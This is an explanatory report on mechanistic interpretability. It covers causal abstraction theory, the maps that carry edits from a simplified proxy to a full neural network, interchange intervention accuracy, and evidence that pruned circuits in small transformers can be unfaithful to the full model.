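# Mapping a simplified explanation of a neural network onto the full network for causal intervention

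## The task: carrying an edit from a simple explanation to the real network

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that studies the computation inside a trained neural network to explain how the network produces its outputs. A large language model has billions of internal numbers, so researchers usually explain it with something simpler, such as a few of its parts, a short algorithm, or a second model that is easier to read. In this report, the *full network* is the trained network, and the *proxy* is the simpler thing offered as its explanation.

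People want a proxy partly because, if the explanation is right, they can use it to work out which part to change and then make the same change in the full network. An *intervention* sets or alters the value of some part during a run and lets the rest of the computation continue from there. The *intervention map* is the rule that turns an intervention on the proxy into one on the full network, or the reverse.

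### A quotation mark, edited in one model and changed in another

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) worked through a case small enough to follow from end to end. Their full network was a four-layer "dense" language model, in which almost every connection has some strength. Their proxy was another four-layer model, which they trained while holding most of its connections at zero so that a person can trace what feeds into what. The task was to close a Python string with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it.

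In the proxy, Gao and colleagues found one number, at the input to the last attention layer, that tracks which kind of quote opened the string. They supplied a prompt with a double-quoted string and changed this number to its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model may not have a single number that does the same job, so they carried the change over using *bridges*, which they had trained together with the proxy. At each of many points in the two models, an encoder converts the dense model's internal state into the proxy's, and a decoder converts it back. The decoder is linear, so multiplying a change in the proxy by a matrix gives the corresponding change in the dense model. When they applied that change, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

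A second trial used the fact that Python puts a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. Gao and colleagues gave the models code ending in `return True` and pushed one of the proxy's numbers towards the value it would have after `while True`. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than in the first trial, and they describe this result as consistent with a partial edit. They picked the number to edit in each trial by hand and call this part of their work preliminary. The two trials show that an edit can carry over to the dense model, but not whether that model changed in the same way as the proxy or was only pushed towards the right answer.

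### The square that should close

That question has an exact form. Picture a square with the full network along the top and the proxy along the bottom, each before the edit on the left and after it on the right. There are two ways from the top left corner to the bottom right. One can translate the full network's state into the proxy's terms and then intervene on the proxy. Or one can make the matching intervention on the full network, let it run, and translate the result. If the map is right, both ways end in the same place, and the square closes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, put this at the centre of a formal theory of when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is

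τ(N under i) = P under ω(i)

where N is the full network, P the proxy, i an intervention on the full network, ω(i) its counterpart on the proxy, and τ the rule that translates the values found in one into values of the other. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) credits the underlying idea to Beckers and Halpern, who in 2019 required the same consistency of causal models in general.

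A neuron can match a proxy variable on every input and still be the wrong place to carry over an edit. Suppose the proxy adds three numbers in two steps, first S = a + b and then S + c. The full network computes the same sum, but two neurons, u and v, each hold a + b, and the output is their average plus c. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4, both the proxy and the full network output 7. Setting S to 9 in the proxy changes its output to 13. Setting only u to 9 in the full network doesn't reproduce this, even though u equals S on every input, because v still holds 3. The average is then 6, and the output is 10. Setting both neurons to 9 gives 13.

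In the same sum, if S is read as the average of u and v, an intervention that sets only u has no counterpart in the proxy, because it fixes half of S and leaves the other half dependent on the input. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) contains a similar example, and Geiger and colleagues allow for such cases by defining ω on only some interventions. Conversely, an intervention on S can have many counterparts in the full network. For example, S can be set to 9 by setting both neurons to 9, or by setting u to 10 and v to 8. The choice makes no difference here, but it may in a network with nonlinear steps, and whoever carries the edit from the proxy to the full network has to make it.

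### The parts of a transformer that an edit can reach

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind present-day language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vector passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

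h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. This running total is the *residual stream*. An *attention head* moves information from one token's position to another's, and a layer has several of them working in parallel. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each position separately. Since every part only adds to the stream, the state at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of everything before it, and a researcher can replace one head's contribution while leaving the earlier ones as they were.

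A *component* is any part of a network or proxy that one can edit separately, and its *activation* is the number or vector it produces on a given input. The smallest component is a *neuron*, a single coordinate of a layer's vector. Neurons are often poor units of explanation because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead edit a *direction*, a weighted combination of neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that directions are harder to search than neurons or attention heads, which one can list and try in turn. There are infinitely many directions, and finding a useful one usually means learning parameters that are not part of the network.

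Transformers also *normalise* the residual stream, which includes rescaling the vector to a standard size, before passing it to the next set of heads or the next MLP. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so a large edit to one component changes how strongly all the unedited components affect later computations.

### The standard test task

Much of the work on circuits and maps uses one task, *indirect object identification* (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The prompts come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

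Their main measure was the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A short algorithm can do the task: find all the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues also identified a *circuit* of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out the behaviour. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others keep attention off it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

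### Removing a component, and staying within its range

To isolate a circuit or test whether a component matters, researchers *ablate* an activation by replacing it with something meant to carry no relevant information. The three common replacements are zero (zero ablation), the component's average over some set of inputs (mean ablation), and its value on another input drawn at random (resampling ablation).

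Setting a neuron to zero can be a drastic change. If the neuron normally sits near 5, later parts of the network may depend on that 5 as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and switched to mean ablation, which replaces a value with its average over a chosen set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever is constant, so what it removes depends on the choice of inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that some name had occurred twice. Gao and colleagues also used mean ablation but averaged over their model's whole training distribution, so they removed different information.

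Such details affect a proxy's measured *faithfulness*, the degree to which it works as the full network does. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examines three published circuits, including the IOI circuit, and finds that their scores are highly sensitive to the experimental set-up. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without its ablation method.

Ablation with zero is one example of a wider problem. An intervention is within range if it produces activations of a kind the network has on ordinary inputs, and out of range otherwise. This applies to combinations of values as well as single values. In the sum above, 10 and 8 are both ordinary values for a neuron, but u and v are always equal on real inputs, so setting one to 10 and the other to 8 is out of range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025)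 shows that many standard methods push activations out of range, and notes that some experiments multiply a value by up to 15.

This can be harmless, but it can also give the expected answer for the wrong reason if the odd activation triggers a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen, while Wu and colleagues dispute how common it is in practice. An edit carried over from a proxy is especially prone to this problem, since a value that is ordinary in the proxy may translate into one the full network never has.

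### Three kinds of proxy

How much work the map takes depends a good deal on what the proxy is.

The simple explanation may be a part of the full network, such as the 26-head IOI circuit. Each head in the circuit is then a head in GPT-2 small, and its activations are vectors of the same size in the same coordinates, so one can copy an edit across unchanged. But the head may not do the same job in both settings, because its contribution can depend on other heads, and the circuit replaces the outputs of heads outside it with averages. Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the name to the output only after the heads that normally do so have been ablated.

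A hypothesised algorithm, like the three steps for IOI, instead has variables that a person already understands, and it gives a definite prediction for any edit. If the repeated name is changed from John to Mary, the output should change from Mary to John. But the three steps don't specify which heads or directions in GPT-2 small hold the repeated name, or which vector there stands for "Mary". The researcher has to supply an *alignment*, which assigns each proxy variable to a part of the full network and includes a rule for translating values between them.

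The proxy may also be a separately trained model, as in the quotation mark example. The map-maker can run it on any input and edit any part of it. If it has the same number of layers as the full network, the map-maker also has a rough idea of where to look, but by default has no other guide. Two networks can produce the same outputs with different internal algorithms, so a circuit in the proxy may not exist in the full network. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. Some designs, called replacement models, stay closer to the full network by replacing only some of its parts with readable ones.

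### Two routes to a map

One way to carry an edit across is to rely on the structure of the two models. If the proxy and the full network share a graph, the map sends each component to itself. If part of the proxy stands in for a particular layer, the map sends that part to that layer. The designers can also build in a translation during training, as Gao and colleagues did. They trained each bridge to predict one model's activations from the other's. They also ran hybrids, in which the computation starts in one model and crosses to the other partway, and trained the proxy to keep the hybrid's output close to the dense model's. Every activation at a bridged point therefore had a translation before they chose which one to edit.

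The other approach is to infer each component's role by experiment and then match components with the same role. The basic method is *activation patching*, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another to see what it causes. Wang and colleagues used a refined version. Working backwards from the output, they replaced one head's contribution at a time with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names and recorded how far the logit difference fell. This identified a few heads late in the network. They then tested whether those heads copy names in general. The three main ones put the name they were given among their top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These heads plausibly perform the algorithm's last step, "output the one that is left".

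A stricter experiment uses an *interchange intervention*, which patches the proxy and the full network at aligned places, and then compares the two outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of cases in which the outputs agree. It directly tests the square, at least for the outputs.

In practice people combine these routes. Gao and colleagues had a built-in translation but still used ablations to decide which of the proxy's numbers was worth editing. The routes differ in how much computation they need and how much of the network they cover. A shared graph needs no extra computation. A built-in translation requires training a second model, and weight-sparse models of the kind Gao and colleagues used need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of dense models of similar ability. Testing components exhaustively takes at least one run of the full network per component, and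 directions cannot be tested exhaustively. A structural map extends to components that nobody has tested, whereas an experimental map depends on the behaviour, inputs and measure the experimenter chose.

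## Writing down the map and the condition it must meet

To check whether the square closes for a particular network, we have to write both models in the same form and specify the rule τ that translates states, the map ω that pairs interventions, and the interventions for which the square should close.

### From an alignment to an intervention map

A neural network and a short algorithm can both be described as a *causal model*. A causal model has a list of variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of others. In a neural network, the variables are neurons and the weights determine the mechanisms. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a constant. A *state* assigns a value to every variable in the model, whether or not any input produces that combination.

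Geiger and colleagues define an alignment in *Causal Abstraction* as having two parts. The first assigns each proxy variable its own non-empty group of network components. No component belongs to two groups, and the components that the proxy ignores go into a leftover group. The second part is a function for each proxy variable that maps its group's activations to a value of that variable. Every value of the variable must come from some pattern of activations.

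The worked example is a small network that takes two pairs of shapes as input. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proxy has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and its output compares the two. The alignment maps the first variable to four neurons in the first hidden layer and the second variable to the other four. The network's output counts as "true" if one output neuron is more active than the other. The neurons in the later hidden layers go into the leftover group.

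Applying these functions group by group translates a whole network state into a proxy state, so the alignment fixes τ. It also fixes ω. An intervention i on the network has the intervention j on the proxy as its counterpart when

{ τ(n) : n is a network state that agrees with i } = { p : p is a proxy state that agrees with j }

In words, i corresponds to j if translating every network state with the values that i sets gives exactly the set of proxy states with the values that j sets. At most one j can satisfy this for a given i, so the translation of states already determines ω. In the earlier sum, where the neurons u and v each hold a + b, the proxy variable S has the group {u, v}, and its function can be the average. Setting both neurons to 9 gives S = 9 and leaves everything else free, so the corresponding proxy intervention sets S to 9.

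Setting only u to 9 leaves v free to take any value, so the average can also take any value, and the translated states are all the states the proxy has. The rule therefore pairs this intervention with no intervention on the proxy. But setting u to 9 does change the network's output, so the square doesn't commute.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the same problem with a physical example. The detailed model contains an object's mass, height and velocity, and the simple model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass while leaving height and velocity free still allows every pair of energies, so the rule matches this intervention to doing nothing in the simple model. But changing the mass of a moving object above the ground changes both energies. Beckers and Halpern therefore permit only interventions that set all three quantities together.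 Geiger and colleagues instead let a translation function be undefined for some activations. If the function for S covers only cases in which u equals v, then setting u alone produces states without a translation, so that intervention has no counterpart in the simple model.

The proxy is a *constructive abstraction* of the network under an alignment if, for every intervention on the network that has a counterpart on the proxy, running the network with the intervention and then mapping its state to the proxy gives the same state as running the proxy with the counterpart. Beckers and Halpern, who introduced the term, also require every possible intervention on the proxy to be the counterpart of at least one on the network.

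### What each condition keeps out

An earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, was looser: it required the square to commute but let people choose ω separately from τ. Beckers and Halpern developed their conditions by constructing pairs of models that satisfy this looser definition but shouldn't.

Two unrelated models can meet the condition if each has only one possible input and the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. The square commutes if τ maps every state of the first model to the one state that the second ever reaches, and a map built the same way works in the other direction. A proxy has to match the network only on the inputs and interventions that are tested, so any proxy can pass a small enough set of tests. *Neural Causal Abstractions* makes the same point about sparse sets of interventions, which leave only a weak connection between the two models.

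A second pair of models shows why ω has to follow from τ. In the first model X₂ copies X₁, in the second the two variables are independent, and τ leaves all values unchanged. If we can choose ω freely, we can pair "set X₁ to 1" in the first model with "set both to 1" in the second, and the test passes even though only the first model has a causal link between the variables. When ω follows from τ, "set X₁ to 1" pairs with "set X₁ to 1". X₂ then changes only in the first model, so the test fails.

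Requiring the translation to reach every proxy value rules out proxies with unused parts. Suppose someone adds a switch to a correct proxy, and the proxy behaves arbitrarily when the switch is off. If every network state translates into a proxy state with the switch on, no test checks the arbitrary behavior. Without the requirement, an explanation could therefore contain any amount of invented mechanism and still pass.

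The separate groups prevent two proxy variables from sharing components. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a 100-by-100 grid of black or white pixels, where one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500, and no change to the pixels can set one count while leaving the other free.

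This last condition is too strict if the groups consist of neurons, because two directions in a layer usually involve many of the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow an invertible change of coordinates first, such as a rotation of the layer's activation space, and then form groups from the new coordinates. Distributed alignment search, covered in a later section, learns the rotation. The definition doesn't limit how complicated the change of coordinates can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, the test excludes almost nothing.

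### From the proxy back to the network

The map ω runs from the network to the proxy. Using a proxy to edit a network requires a map in the other direction, which the definitions don't supply. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the detailed model has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the simple model has only each group's number of votes in favour. Setting one group's total to 20 corresponds to more than 570 million choices of who votes yes. A network's activations are real numbers, so there are usually infinitely many choices.

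*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) distinguishes instructions that specify a value from those that don't. "Intervene on S" translates directly to the network because the alignment names the group {u, v}, but "set S to 9" may match several settings of u and v, and the alignment doesn't determine which to use. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines ω as a map from the proxy down to the network and treats it as part of the explanation under test. This seems right for anyone who intends to edit the network, because two people with the same proxy and groups could set the activations differently, and one could succeed while the other fails.

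If the abstraction is exact, the choice makes no difference to anything the proxy describes. Suppose two permitted network interventions i and i′ both have the counterpart j. The square closes for each of them, so

τ(N under i) = P under j = τ(N under i′)

For a map that holds only approximately, this argument fails and the choice matters.

One option is to invert the translation, as the decoders in the bridges of Gao and colleagues do. This gives a definite answer for any proxy value, including values that no input produces, but the network may never have the resulting activations on its own. Another option is to make the smallest change that gives the desired value. In the sum, with u and v both at 3, the smallest change that brings their average to 9 sets both to 9. The network can reach that state, but in a less tidy network this may not be so. A third option is to average the group's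 activations over all inputs on which the proxy variable has the desired value. This removes the peculiarities of any single input, but the average may be a state that the network never has.

The usual choice in this literature is to copy activations from a run on another input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the same two-step proxy as before and another network that adds three numbers. The *base* input is (1, 2, 3), and the *source* input is (4, 5, 6). Running the proxy on the source gives a first partial sum of 9. Putting that 9 into the proxy's run on the base changes the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, one records the source run's activations at the place that supposedly holds the partial sum and copies them into the run on the base. If the network also outputs 12, it agrees with the proxy on this interchange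 intervention.

With copying, nobody has to write down the translation function for the intermediate variable, because the network's activations on an input stand for the proxy's value on the same input. Geiger and colleagues note that this can fail when two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the proxy variable. In that case no translation function exists and the alignment is wrong. Copying also uses activations that the network really produces. But they include everything else the source run left in those components, and they are inserted among activations from a different input, so the combination may be one the network never produces on its own.

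### A network with four right answers and six wrong swaps

For one proxy variable V, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define IIA as

IIA = (1 / |X|²) · Σ 1[ P(b, V ← s) = κ( N(b, Π(V) ← s) ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of a base b and a source s from the set of inputs X, and |X| is the number of inputs. P(b, V ← s) is the proxy's output on b when V is set to the value it takes on s. N(b, Π(V) ← s) is the network's output on b when Π(V), the group of components aligned with V, is set to the values it takes on s. The function κ turns the network's raw output into an answer, for instance by picking the option with the highest score, and 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. If there are several variables, we also average over them.

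They illustrate it with a network that computes logical "and". It takes two Boolean inputs, x₁ and x₂, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so there are four possible inputs in all. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. On ordinary inputs it makes no mistakes.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
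| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

The proxy has a variable V₁ that copies x₁ and a variable V₂ that copies x₂, and it outputs "true" if both are true. The alignment pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. Four bases and four sources make 16 ordered pairs, and swapping either V₁ or V₂ in each pair gives 32 interchange interventions.

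With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping V₁ in the proxy makes it true. V₂ is still true, so the proxy outputs "true". In the network, the same swap gives h₁ its source value of 0.45, while h₂ keeps its base value of 0.50. The total is 0.95, below 1, so the network outputs "false". The network is correct on every ordinary input, but none of those inputs produces this pair of hidden values, so they don't test this case.

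With V₁ swapped, the proxy outputs "true" in only four of the 16 cases, when x₁ is true in the source and x₂ is true in the base. The network's totals in those cases are 1.05, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.95. Only the first is greater than 1, so the network outputs "false" in the other three and disagrees with the proxy. Both models output "false" in the remaining 12 cases. Swapping V₂ produces the same totals with base and source exchanged, which adds three more mismatches. The two models therefore agree on 26 of 32 interventions, an IIA of 81.25%.

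One of the mismatches shows why the choice among network states matters. With (true, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping V₁ should change nothing, because V₁ is true on both inputs. But h₁ represents "true" as 0.50 on the base and 0.45 on the source. The swap therefore lowers the total from 1.05 to exactly 1.00, and the output changes to "false".

The score of 81.25% is also less impressive than it looks, because a network that always output "false" would score 75%. The proxy outputs "true" after eight of the 32 interventions, and the network agrees on two of those eight. The score also depends on how ties are counted. Four of the six mismatches are exact ties at 1.00, and if ties counted as "true", the network would give the same four ordinary answers but have an IIA of 30/32, or 93.75%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines IIA more strictly,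 counting a pair of inputs as a success only if the swap works for every proxy variable. The six mismatches here fall on six different pairs, so by that definition the same network scores 10/16, or 62.5%.

### Exact and approximate maps

An exact abstraction has no mismatches. Geiger and colleagues chose the shape-comparing network's weights by hand to meet this condition. With three shapes in four positions, the network has 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 base–source pairs for swapping one intermediate variable. Swapping both variables from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Their code confirms that intervening on the network gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the simplified explanation. Trained networks rarely match their explanations exactly, and a language model has too many pairs to run them all.

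Measuring how close the square comes to commuting requires three choices: how to measure the distance between the two results, how often each intervention occurs in the test, and how to summarise the distances in one number. IIA measures distance by whether the outputs agree and summarises by averaging. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates the general case with a proxy that adds only multiples of ten. Rounding two whole numbers down to multiples of ten and then adding them gives either the true sum rounded down to a multiple of ten, or ten less than that. The result is too low whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so if all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, while the largest is 10.

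*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which introduced graded versions of the theory, uses the largest distance rather than the average. By that standard the "and" network fails completely, because at least one swap gives the wrong answer. The average is useful for estimating how often the proxy's predictions will be right. The worst case is more useful to someone who plans to rely on one particular edit or worries about rare inputs, but sampling cannot compute it on a large network.

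The meaning of a fidelity score depends partly on how often each intervention occurs. In Asiaee's formulation, the score is an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. A common design swaps each proxy variable with some fixed probability. With ten variables, a probability of 0.1 swaps one on average, while 0.5 swaps five, which is a much harsher test. The two scores measure different things even when the proxy, the network and the alignment are the same.

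Sampling error is the easier part to control. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding guarantees an estimate within ε of the true average, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples. For two percentage points either way at 95% confidence, that is about 4,600 interventions. The guarantee holds only if one fixes n in advance, and it covers only the distributions from which the samples came.

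If every base is its own source, the swaps change nothing and IIA only measures how often the proxy and the network give the same output. This choice of interventions is the most permissive and the least informative. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) tests it on small networks that classify images of digits, built so that every permitted intervention can be run. Accuracy on held-out images like those used in training couldn't identify what information a network was using from the images. The intended proxy mispredicted the results of 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

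### What a high score leaves open

A proxy may hold on one part of the input space and fail on another, and an average doesn't show where it fails. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are each true half the time. They deliberately searched for the final answer too early in the network and found a location with an IIA of about 0.78. The swaps worked among inputs for which "A and B" is false. On those inputs the answer is C, so a location that holds only C can be mistaken for one that holds the answer. Such a location would have an IIA of about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78, because a swap would fail only when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between base and source, which happens in 3/16 of cases.

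A second experiment aimed to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts about the city in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The overall IIA on held-out pairs was 14.3%, but it was around 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. An evaluator who drew bases and sources from only one language would therefore have reported a nearly perfect map. Same-language swaps are also the easiest to pass, because exchanging "English" for "English" should leave the answer unchanged. The network passes as long as the copied activations don't disrupt the answer, whether or not they carry the language.

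To interpret an IIA score, a reader needs to know how often the swap should have changed the output, and the score on those cases alone. In the "and" network, 16 of the 32 swaps leave the proxy variable unchanged. Of the other 16, only eight should change the output, and the network gets four of these right.

Interchange interventions also leave out most of what one can do to a network. They use only values that the network produces on some input, or after earlier swaps of the same kind. Sutter and colleagues call these input-restricted interventions and point out that abstraction under them is weaker than abstraction under the full definition, though people test the weaker form in practice. Input-restricted interventions exclude edits that double an activation or push it part of the way towards another value. Gao and colleagues made such an edit when they pushed a number in their sparse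 model towards its value after `while True`. Even a perfect IIA between their two models would not have shown how the dense model should respond.

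## Using the same component in both: circuits cut out of the network

The simplest way to get a map from structure is to use part of the full network as the proxy, as with the IOI circuit, so that edits need no translation. In the notation above, this *identity map* consists of a τ that keeps the activations of the circuit's components and drops the rest, and an ω that leaves every intervention on those components unchanged.

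The identity map covers every value of every kept component, including values that no input produces. It also has nothing that someone could tune to pass a test, so a failed test is evidence against the circuit itself.

It does assume that a component keeps its role when the parts around it are ablated. This can fail because the component receives constants from the ablated parts, so its own activation on a given sentence may change. It can also fail because later components have fewer other inputs, so the same edit may have a larger or smaller effect on them. The earlier sum, in which the neurons u and v both hold a + b, shows only the second failure, since u holds the same value in the circuit as in the network. Deleting v and doubling u's contribution gives a circuit that is right on every input. But with the same inputs as before, setting u to 9 changes the circuit's output from 7 to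 13 and the network's only to 10.

### Learning which components to keep

Gao and colleagues cut circuits out of their weight-sparse models with a learned *mask*, a list of which nodes to keep. Their nodes are very small: single neurons, single coordinates inside an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has a trainable number between −1 and 1. If the number is above zero, the node stays. Otherwise its average activation replaces it, for every prompt and at every token. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

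task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets how much each extra node costs. A step from "drop" to "keep" has no useful gradient, so in the backward pass they substitute the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. The task loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Their usual target of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86%. After training, they search for the number of nodes that just reaches the target. They also fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, because the cut-down models are often badly calibrated, and they say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

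By this method, circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with comparable training loss. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits contain nodes that the model needs.

But the objective doesn't compare the circuit's node activations, or even its output, with the full network's. The task loss depends only on the right answer, whether or not the full network would give it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard, under which it should be acceptable to replace a discarded node with any value it takes on ordinary text. They argue that replacing nodes with their averages is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing activations out of range should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for a mask picked at random,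 but optimisation searches an enormous number of masks and can settle on one of the rare ones for which out-of-range activations help.

### What the masks found in small models

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for such cases in two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Another was a simplified form of IOI, in which "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" should continue with "her". A third was to choose between a full stop and a question mark. The pruning method was close to the original, but it set discarded nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages. The main result of the earlier work mostly held up. On the pronoun and IOI tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

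Drori then changed the pronoun task into nonsense. The right answer was now "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word a typical probability above 95%. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and someone who saw only its size and loss could mistake it for a real finding about the model.

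One circuit for the real pronoun task uses a single attention head. A head compares a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each token up to that point, then uses the matches to weight an average of the tokens' *value* vectors. In the full model, this head puts a large weight on the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so every token gets the same weight. It still produces the right pronoun because the value nodes it keeps are strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, so an even average still carries the name's gender.

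The same edit can have a much larger effect in the full model than in the circuit. In a sentence of eight tokens, changing a value node at the name moves the head's output in the circuit by an eighth of that change. If the head in the full model puts nearly all its weight on the name, its output would move by nearly the whole change. The circuit also provides no way to redirect the head to another name, because it lacks the parts that select the name.

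Drori also found nodes whose meaning changes after pruning. One node is negative on female names in an IOI circuit but positive on male names in the full model. It is close to zero on other words in both. If it is also close to zero on names of the other gender, its values on names differ between the two by a constant offset. Copying its value from a male name to a female one would then push both models the same way, but setting it to zero would make a female name look male in the circuit and a male name look female in the full model. The mismatch is worse in the other two examples. In the circuit, one node tracks the gender of the first name in the prompt, but in the full model its activation at the last word, where the model predicts the answer, doesn't depend on that name. Another node separates questions from statements only in the circuit.

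The last test used new inputs. In the simplified IOI task, the pronoun should match the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules fit: use the gender of the first name, or use the opposite of the gender of the second. The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On those prompts, the full model, which was 3,072 numbers wide, gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been following the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. They follow the rule that the model doesn't use, which would mean that changing the second name from male to female flips the answer.

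*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports much more agreement between runs, with highly consistent circuits across five random starts for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B. This agreement shows that the search is stable, but the circuit could still be wrong. If two rules give the same outputs on all the prompts, every run may settle on the same wrong rule.

### How normalisation amplifies a small circuit

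Normalisation may be part of the explanation. Pruning removes most of the contributions to the residual stream, so the vector that reaches the final normalisation is smaller than in the full model, as Drori confirmed by measurement. Rescaling this vector to the standard size enlarges the contributions that remain.

Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction that raises the right answer's logit, and the whole vector has size 10. Dividing by the size gives a component of 2/10 = 0.2 in that direction. A circuit with only two of those nodes adds 0.2 in total, but if its whole vector has size 1, the component after division is also 0.2, so both models boost the right answer equally. Setting one of the two shared nodes to zero lowers the component by 0.01 in the full model and by about 0.1 in the circuit, so the circuit overstates the effect of the edit roughly tenfold.

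To block this, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved its scaling factors and used them in the circuit instead of the circuit's own. With the scaling frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On new inputs, in this case same-gender prompts, freezing produced better circuits in the model of width 3,072 but worse ones in a model of width 1,024. Each set of 100 runs shared one choice of training settings, so the luck of that choice could explain the difference. Freezing is still the better default for predicting the size of an edit's effect because it removes a known distortion, though it doesn't make the circuit faithful in other respects.

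### The replies, and the comparison with lottery tickets

One commenter on the post called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change "very crisp". They were surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because their own team had generally found the opposite, and were curious about models trained without normalisation. The choice of ablation limits what the tests establish. Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Drori presents the results as evidence against the pruning algorithm, not against weight-sparse training.

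A second commenter, who had seen similar failures when pruning a different kind of graph, suggested that in a large network one can produce almost any output by ablating nodes whose effects cancel in the right way. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that this mattered for identifying the right nodes.

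Drori had also cited a finding that masks alone can make networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. A commenter asked whether this was just the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which says that a large random network contains small subnetworks that, if trained on their own, do about as well as the whole. The commenter compared it to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one finds a usable screw, which wouldn't prove that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose. The commenter later accepted the correction that lottery tickets are trained after they are picked out, whereas the masked networks kept their random weights.

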